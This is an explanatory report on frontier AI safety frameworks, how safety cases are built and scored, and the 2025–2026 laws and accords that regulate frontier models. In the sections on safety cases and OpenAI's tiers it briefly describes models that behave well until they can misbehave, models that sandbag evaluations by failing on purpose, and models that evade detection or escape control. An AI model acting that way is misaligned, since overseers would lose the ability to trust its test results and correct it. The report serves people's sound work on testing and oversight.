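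The panel made much the same complaints as SaferAI. Thresholds were rarely quantitative, OpenAI's leaders could override their own safety advisers, and Google DeepMind had no mechanism for auditing its framework. Reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and for clauses that relax safeguards when competitors have weaker ones.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

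*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, makes a harsher criticism. The paper, which gives their own views and not those of the whole institute, examines five companies' frameworks, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. It argues that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the remaining risk as acceptable without estimating it.

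A list of foreseeable dangers can fail even for a harm it includes. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by assuming that each harm requires a minimum set of abilities, but Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no single minimum. Someone could engineer a pathogen with the help of a model that has deep practical knowledge of biology, one that can learn any skill, or one that is very good at planning and delegating. A threshold based on biological knowledge would miss the last two models.

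Collman and colleagues also object that companies write about test results as if they were facts about the model. They add the words "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. This qualification matters because a developer that admits its tests may have missed something has a reason to estimate how often that happens and to add protection accordingly.

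The best example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the dangers it hadn't tested for posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because persuasion was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept an argument that the risk from persuasion is below some percentage. They don't accept a lack of understanding as a reason to leave it out, since a poorly understood risk could be large.

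They want published estimates, each with an explanation, of the total risk a company is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests raise false alarms or miss real dangers, and how much remaining risk it will accept. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

Critics could object that such figures would be guesses, especially for dangers nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues answer that an honest estimate will have a wide range where understanding is poor, and that critics can argue with a published guess but not with an unstated one. They expect the companies' figures to look poorly justified once others can examine them. They also think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so almost any reassuring figure looks wrong to them. Their point about missing estimates doesn't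 depend on that belief. Stelling and colleagues reviewed later versions of several of the frameworks and didn't find the estimates either.

If an AI accident could be irreversible, the industry may not get decades to improve its risk management by trial and error. Society could learn from car crashes because no number of them could end civilisation. Still, the companies' best defence is that every safety discipline started out crude. Collman and colleagues concede that a new industry usually takes decades of trial and error to develop sound risk management, and that people bought mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that vague commitments can be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

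The strength of the defence depends on which failing it is meant to excuse. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of AI risk management into those where scientists lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but haven't done it. Estimating the probability that a model will help criminals succeed is a problem of the first kind. Companies have no established figure to use, so a rough first estimate is the most anyone could expect.

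Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no executive officer for risk, although neither role requires new science. Companies that can't yet calculate a risk can also still ask the people who would bear it how much is acceptable. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance, and it scored 10%.

Some proposed remedies keep the frameworks and try to make them easier to check. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research notes that reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" means for someone trying to make a weapon. He wants standards bodies to agree on a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components from which a dangerous ability develops, so that companies would measure the same things. He also wants developers to write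 safety cases at set points in a model's development and deployment, and to choose safeguards according to how much confidence those cases justify. Developers would then have to explain why their chosen thresholds and safeguards, taken together, would keep the risk at an acceptable level, an argument Stelling and colleagues found in none of the twelve frameworks.

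## How a safety case is built, and how the idea reached AI

British regulators have required companies to make this kind of argument for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry. In several other dangerous industries, companies mainly had to follow detailed rules about equipment design. A plant could meet every rule and still be dangerous if nobody had considered how its parts might fail together. Buhl and colleagues report that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

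A fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha burned. An inspector with a list of required equipment would probably have missed both problems, because they arose from how people worked together. Cullen's 1990 report recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992.

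The change shifted the burden of proof to the operator. An inspector with a checklist has to find a broken rule to stop an operator, whereas a safety case requires the operator to convince the regulator that the risk is acceptable. The regulator can refuse permission just because the argument is weak. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must approve a case before they license the operator. The operator chooses its own methods, which makes sense when it knows more about its plant than the regulator does.

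But outsiders can check compliance with rules more easily than they can assess a safety case, and regulators can enforce rules more consistently. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and its approval depends on the reviewer's judgement. A careless review can reduce it to what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

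A long chain of reasoning is hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common notations. One of them, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), is named after its three main elements. Each argument in a CAE diagram links a claim to the evidence or smaller claims below it.

Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be checked directly with one that can. For instance, the developer of the hacking model can't observe every criminal who might try to get past its account checks, but it can use the results of a red team's attempts instead. The substitution works only if the red team is about as skilled and patient as the criminals. In CAE, the developer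 writes that assumption next to the argument as a "side-claim". Side-claims deserve close attention because they are easy to leave without evidence, as Goemans and colleagues do with several of theirs.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements and two kinds of connecting line, one for support and one for context. Part of the hacking model's safety case would look like this in the two notations:

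| Part of the case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The account checks keep out three quarters of criminal groups | Claim | Goal |
| Judge the checks by having a red team apply for accounts | Argument | Strategy |
| The red team is as skilled and patient as the criminals | Side-claim | Assumption |
| This is the best method because real criminals won't volunteer | Note on the argument | Justification |
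| Report on the red team's attempts | Evidence | Solution |
| The developer releases the model only through its own service | Wording of the claim | Context |

Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it simpler. Both notations help readers notice a missing step, but they can't show whether the red team is as good as the criminals.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

By early 2024, many people were asking AI developers for evidence of safety without specifying what would count. A proposed Californian law, for example, would have had developers make a "positive safety determination". In March of that year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, tried to fill the gap with a method they took from other British industries. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

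- *Inability*: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- *Control*: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe given the measures that the developer has placed around it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the model to be safe.

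Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models improve. Inability is the simplest argument, but it no longer holds once a model has the dangerous ability. Developers who then argue that the model is trustworthy must address the limits of behavioural tests, including the possibility that a model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably require fundamental research advances. Deference to AI advisers raises the same difficulty, because the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

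"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates 16 example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three.

Clymer and colleagues also set out six steps for assembling a safety case. The developer defines the decision it has to make and the whole system, including software and staff. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. It then assesses the risk from each part, and finally from the parts acting together. The last step matters because a company may run millions of copies of a model. Even if each copy sent a website a harmless number of requests, together they could knock it offline.

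To counter the developer's natural bias, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were invented to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

### From a company's framework to a single model

Buhl and colleagues examined what a safety case would add to developers' existing frameworks. The simplest use is to document that a developer followed its framework for a particular model. A safety case also lets the framework contain broader commitments, such as a promise that safeguards will be sufficient, because the developer must later explain why a given model's safeguards meet that standard. This helps when nobody can yet specify the right safeguards for future models.

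The most demanding use of a safety case is to justify the framework itself. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, for example, it treated a 2.8-fold improvement in weapons planning as the most that would keep the risk acceptable. To show that Opus 4 followed the framework, Anthropic only had to compare the model's result with that figure. A safety case for the framework would also have to justify the figure with evidence of how much a better plan helps someone who must then carry it out.

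Buhl and colleagues recommend that one team write the safety case, another review it and the company's leaders decide. They also think safety cases suit frontier AI better than detailed rules do, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and the few developers involved have the resources for the work. Regulators could still write specific rules for well-understood risks, and could turn good practices from early cases into rules for later models. They want developers to start writing cases now to improve the methods, but warn decision-makers not to rely on the cases until the methods are more robust.

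Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases part of its research in 2024. Two developers had already mentioned them in their policies. Anthropic's outline for ASL-4 included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind listed a safety case checked by a red team among its stronger deployment measures. AISI focused on models more advanced than any that existed then, and on the risks that they might act with great autonomy or that people might lose control of them. Its partners included Apollo Research, Redwood Research, two frontier developers, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues worked.

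AISI didn't think anyone could write a complete case for such models, so it planned to write sketches. A sketch covers one safety method in detail, even if its writers must guess the results of experiments that nobody has run. The guesses make it less reusable than a general template but easier to criticise. AISI expected the 2024 sketches to provide little confidence, partly because researchers disagreed about basic questions, such as whether very capable models would try to undermine safety measures.

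### A small inability case from top to bottom

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, a collaboration between researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, covers only inability. The developer of the hacking model couldn't use the template for that model, because the developer already expects it to make criminals more successful. The same developer might, however, want to release a smaller, weaker model without account checks. The case below applies the template to that hypothetical model, with invented figures.

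*The top claim* is that offering the small model through the company's online service for the next 12 months poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. They assume someone else has decided what is acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. The developer then splits the claim into one about conventional attacks, which people understand well enough to test for, and one about kinds of attack nobody has seen yet.

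*The threat models* each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The developer looks for the easiest attacks, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with a simple attack can't help with a difficult one. It chooses a technical non-expert as the attacker, someone comfortable with computers who has never broken into one, and a regional water company as the target. In one threat model, the attacker uses the small model to find and exploit flaws in the company's software. In the other, he uses it to write malware that spreads through the company's network. The developer claims that in both cases the model wouldn't make him as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice. It asks the national cybersecurity agency to check the list of threat models, because some methods of attack are secret.

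The theory about easy attacks is questionable. Hong and colleagues suggested after their laboratory trial in biology that beginners may not know what to ask a model. A model could therefore be nearly useless to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by also testing the model as an agent, which works on the tasks by itself with suitable software. A skilled attacker could build such an agent and get more from it than from asking the model questions.

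As proxy tasks to stand in for the real attacks, the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. Before testing the model, the developer pays non-experts and apprentices to try the tasks with only the internet for help. It then sets each limit at three quarters of the apprentices' score.

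*The results* are all below the limits:

| Tasks | Non-experts, internet only | Apprentices, internet only | Limit | Non-experts with the model | Model by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in 50 programs | 10% | 48% | 36% | 18% | 12% |
| Exploit known flaws on 50 servers | 6% | 40% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| Write malware for 20 networks | 5% | 40% | 30% | 12% | 10% |

The developer supports its claim of thorough elicitation with a record of the prompts, tools and further training that the evaluators tried, and shows that they stopped only when more effort brought little improvement. Outside reviewers read the transcripts. Further training on worked solutions also makes it harder for the model to "sandbag", or hide an ability by failing on purpose.

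*The defeaters* are the reasons to doubt all this. One is that the malware test is too small. The model solved two tasks out of 20, and the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends to about 32%, above the 30% limit. The developer adds 30 tasks of similar difficulty, and the model solves three. With five successes in 50, the interval's upper end falls to about 22%, which resolves this doubt for practical purposes.

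The number of attempts is another weak point. If the model scored 12% on finding flaws with one attempt per program, four independent attempts would raise its score to about 40%, above the 36% limit. The developer must therefore show that the evaluators allowed as many attempts as a determined attacker would make.

Evaluators who work for the developer might also choose tasks that the model does badly on, since the developer wants to release it. The developer therefore lets outside experts choose the tasks. Better tools could raise the model's own scores after release, but the limits leave some room for this, because those scores would have to triple to reach them. Paid volunteers may also try less hard than real attackers. The developer can offer prizes to encourage them, but probably can't remove this doubt altogether.

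People who want a case to succeed are less likely to find such problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends explicitly assigning outside reviewers to attack the case. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch by accident. One of the people involved thought the reviewers had found the problem partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Under the paper's method, a serious doubt leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported until somebody refutes the doubt, changes the system or the argument, or assesses the remaining risk and openly accepts it.

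*The conditions for withdrawal* matter most for new kinds of attack. The developer can't test the model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so it promises to notice one and respond. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of good monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. The version that Barrett and colleagues analyse is more explicit, and the developer of the small model adopts its deadlines: one day to detect a new attack, five to update the safety case and one to take the model offline.

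The developer commits to withdrawing the model if any of the following happens:

- A retest with newly available tools puts its score above any of the limits.
- Investigators find that attackers have used it for a kind of attack that the case doesn't cover, and a revised case can't show that the risk is still acceptable.
- The 12 months end before reviewers have approved a new case.

Seven days may be too long, since an attack could do most of its damage within hours. The developer would also lose money by withdrawing the model, and Goemans and colleagues list that incentive among their defeaters. The developer could give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. If it had published the weights instead of offering an online service, it couldn't withdraw the model, and it would need to anticipate much more in the safety case from the start.

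### How doubt accumulates

The developer's case now depends on three main claims: the model gives non-experts too little help with finding and exploiting flaws, it gives them too little help with malware, and the company would respond to new attacks in time. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

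So the reviewers should be only about 86% confident in the whole, even though no single claim looks weak. Barrett and colleagues call this the product method. They also describe a more cautious "sum of doubts" method, which adds the three 5% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, giving 85%. By the rules of probability, the answer can't be lower than that, whether or not the claims are independent. It can be at most 95%, which would require the three claims always to be true or false together.

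The side-claims add further doubt. If the reviewers are also 95% confident that the developer has chosen the right threat models, the total falls to 81%. Barrett and colleagues worked through the part of the template that covers the seven-day response, which has seven components once they count the side-claims. To be 95% confident in that part alone, with equal confidence *p* in each component, a reviewer needs

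*p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for claims about how people will use and respond to AI. A complete case has many more components, so it would need even higher confidence in each one. Even 95% confidence overall may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

The 86% measures confidence in the argument and doesn't mean there is a 14% chance of a disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. If the small model's case is wrong, the risk is higher than the developer claimed, perhaps slightly or even enormously. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, it would be easier to show that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below some figure than that the model poses no cyber risk.

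Multiplying probabilities also penalises thoroughness. Every extra uncertain claim lowers the total, so a detailed case scores worse than a vague one that leaves the same assumptions unstated. A second, separate argument for the same claim raises the total. If two arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. But two arguments that depend on the same volunteers may fail together.

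The 95% figures usually come from somebody's judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts in a Delphi survey with language models, so that others could more easily reproduce the estimates and read the reasoning behind them. But the models could all share the same mistaken assumption.

Such figures are more useful for deciding what to work on. Suppose the reviewers have 95% confidence in each of the claims about flaws and malware but only 80% in the company's response to new attacks, which gives 72% overall. Raising the 80% to 90% would increase the total to 81%, while raising one of the 95% figures to 99% would increase it only to 75%. Barrett and colleagues would also consider how likely each doubt is to be justified and how much work it would take to find out. They suggest starting early on any doubt that might force a major redesign, because the redesign could make other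 tests worthless.

### Keeping the case true after release

Safety engineers expect a safety case to last as long as the system does. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer sketch its argument while designing a model, when it can still change the training data or plan better safeguards. Feakins and colleagues of the University of York complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and don't adequately cover the choices made before it.

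New tools and attacks can make the evidence out of date after release, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to track the figures their cases depend on and to specify what would trigger a revision, such as a new jailbreak.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed automating part of this process in what they called a dynamic safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that the system connects claims to live measurements, known as safety performance indicators, and helps people revise the case when the measurements change. For the small model, a suitable indicator would be its monthly score on the 50 programs with the best public tools. A rise from 12% to 25% could alert the safety team, and a score above 36% would meet the condition for withdrawal. Software can flag a changed score, but a person would have to notice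 if attackers switched to a method that the 50 programs don't test.

Few safety cases for AI include anything like this. Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and found that at most 10% connected their claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Many studies also did not report the quality of their evidence, such as whether it was recent or reproducible.

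Lee and colleagues responded with reusable templates. The writer of a case picks a type of claim, a type of argument that suits it, and the kinds of evidence that the argument needs. Lee and colleagues also provide patterns for four common AI problems: abilities that developers discover only by testing, systems that keep changing, decisions that depend on a threshold, and systems whose safety people can judge only by comparison with something else.

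Comparison is convenient because a developer can often show that a new model is no worse than the old one without measuring the risk of either. Lee and colleagues found that many such arguments never establish that the older system was safe. Small increases can also add up. If each version is allowed up to 5% more incidents than the last, the incident rate could be 63% higher after ten updates (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every version passed its comparison. Comparing each new version with the original as well would reveal the increase.

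Many organisations use a model that another company maintains and may update without telling them. Lee and colleagues illustrate their templates with an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. If such a system ran on an outside supplier's model, a safety case written in January might no longer apply by March because the supplier had updated the model. To keep the case valid, the government would need advance notice of updates or its own tests to detect them.

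## Safety frameworks become legal duties, 2025 and 2026

AI developers' safety frameworks were voluntary at first. A company could promise to test every model, skip a test and face only criticism, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator can refuse to license a plant if the operator's safety case is inadequate. From August 2025, the European Union and then several American states made parts of these frameworks compulsory. Their laws require developers to assess severe risks and disclose how they handle them, but largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

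### The EU's Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Most of the detail on how to meet these requirements is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show this by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

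The chapter turns a framework into a process much like the ISO 31000 cycle. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's version might look like, although METR doesn't believe its example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

*Identification* always includes four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. The developer must also look for other risks that its model's abilities, tendencies or users might create. In METR's example, this work begins at the start of the main training run.

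*Analysis* combines model tests with other evidence, such as incident reports and research on attackers. METR's imaginary developer runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after each fourfold increase. The imaginary developer also does a full assessment before release and usually repeats it at least every six months for its most capable models.

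*Acceptance* is the developer's own decision. The developer defines capability tiers for each risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and adds a safety margin. One of METR's cyber tiers begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The Code doesn't prescribe that figure, so the developer of the imaginary hacking model could propose 80 hours and try to defend it.

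*Mitigation* follows if the risk is too high, and the developer then reassesses the risk. At METR's cyber tier, the developer has to protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers and check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. The security requirements don't apply to a model weaker than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

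*Reporting* means sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In the report, the developer must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also give independent evaluators access to the model, with some exceptions, including for models that are similar to or safer than one the developer has already assessed.

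For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so if the AI Office thinks a tier is too lenient, it may have to dispute it while people are already using the model.

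### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois added SB 315, and by August 2026 ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) counted three states with frontier safety statutes. The table compares the two earlier state laws with the European rules:

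| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office | Publish a framework, follow it, and report publicly on new models | Much the same as California's |
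| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
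| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose any | No audit required |

A company with a turnover of $20 billion a year could face a penalty of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors, but lets the developer choose its own safeguards. The developer must then do what it said, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The law also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

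Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stop training at a certain test score takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider additional measures." Developers can also keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a sign that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if they have to.

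SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many harms. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. At the hacking model's $100,000 per victim, one attack would have to hit 10,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and many separate attacks with the same total cost wouldn't count. Compliance with the law is therefore little evidence that a developer has managed smaller harms that add up.

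### OpenAI's compliance framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, intended to satisfy both California's law and the EU Code. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the company's Preparedness Framework, which remains in use.

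The new document's capability tiers hardly reflect this difference. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers help equivalent to public resources, or material assistance with known attack methods, while Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI doesn't explain why thresholds designed for a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars also suit one costing $1 billion, which a skilled group might cause with less help.

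The biological tiers also follow the earlier framework. At Tier 2, a model can help someone who has basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. At Tier 3, it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process itself through connected equipment.

The tiers for loss of control are harder to apply. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, so the tests might not reveal that it has reached Tier 2. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and considers monitoring after release a better way to handle much of that risk. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, but the Code's list of four risks brought the subject back into its formal assessments.

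Before releasing a model, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on its test results and other evidence. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI promises to document why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This wording closely follows the Code's.

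This comes close to a safety case, which needs an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. OpenAI's document provides for evidence. It also covers part of the scope, because OpenAI promises to state when the justification would fail.

The objective is much vaguer, because OpenAI doesn't say how likely a 50-death incident would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. It also doesn't commit to breaking its conclusion into smaller claims and showing that together they are enough to support it. In its justification, OpenAI could list many good test results and safeguards without explaining why they keep the risk below any particular level.

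OpenAI also doesn't commit to having anyone look for flaws in the argument. It "may" ask outside experts for their views, and its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. It publishes details of its assessments in system cards but doesn't promise to publish the justification. If something undermines the justification for a model covered by the EU Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate. In the safety case for the small hacking model, by contrast, the developer named the events that would make it withdraw the model.

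### The White House accord

The United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI safety in December 2026, but ARI had written in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the government was exercising more power over releases than any of the state laws described above provide, without telling developers what they had to prove.

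On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of oversight: controls on how models behave during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives both sets of findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a method of testing. Each company can therefore choose who evaluates it and largely decide how the testing is done.

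Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside checks and board oversight. According to its text, it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

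### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading attempt to do that in Congress, began as part of a broader proposal. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It also contains an emergency shutdown authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the bill's rulemaking provisions as very strong.

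The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

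Anthropic had meanwhile shared its own draft bill with a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator if the fee didn't depend on the findings. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

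To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt it independently. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would have to arise from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

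Those numbers resemble California's, but SB 53 uses them to define the dangers a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger. A government with the same evidence would have little chance of proving to a judge that a disaster was imminent. The draft nearly reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, where the developer has to show that its system is safe.

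Bullock, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the shutdown power, which is a reasonable argument for restricting it. He thought Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did but was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also thought a bill written in October should have gone further than one from July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar criticism from other safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

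### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls them an "early outline" of legislation. They have five parts:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
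- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use it to improve future frontier models.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each required, and could block models that lacked them even if no disaster was imminent.

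The second and fifth principles would give the government the power that Anthropic's October draft had withheld. Unlike the laws in the table, the fifth would also write into law the central idea of the companies' frameworks, that more capable models need stronger safeguards, and let a public agency set the requirements.

The waiting period is the newest idea, and its effect is the easiest to overestimate. If developers had to wait 60 days before using each model to help build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. That would prevent models from improving their successors within days, but it would still allow very fast progress. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers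 Warn*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a stricter bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

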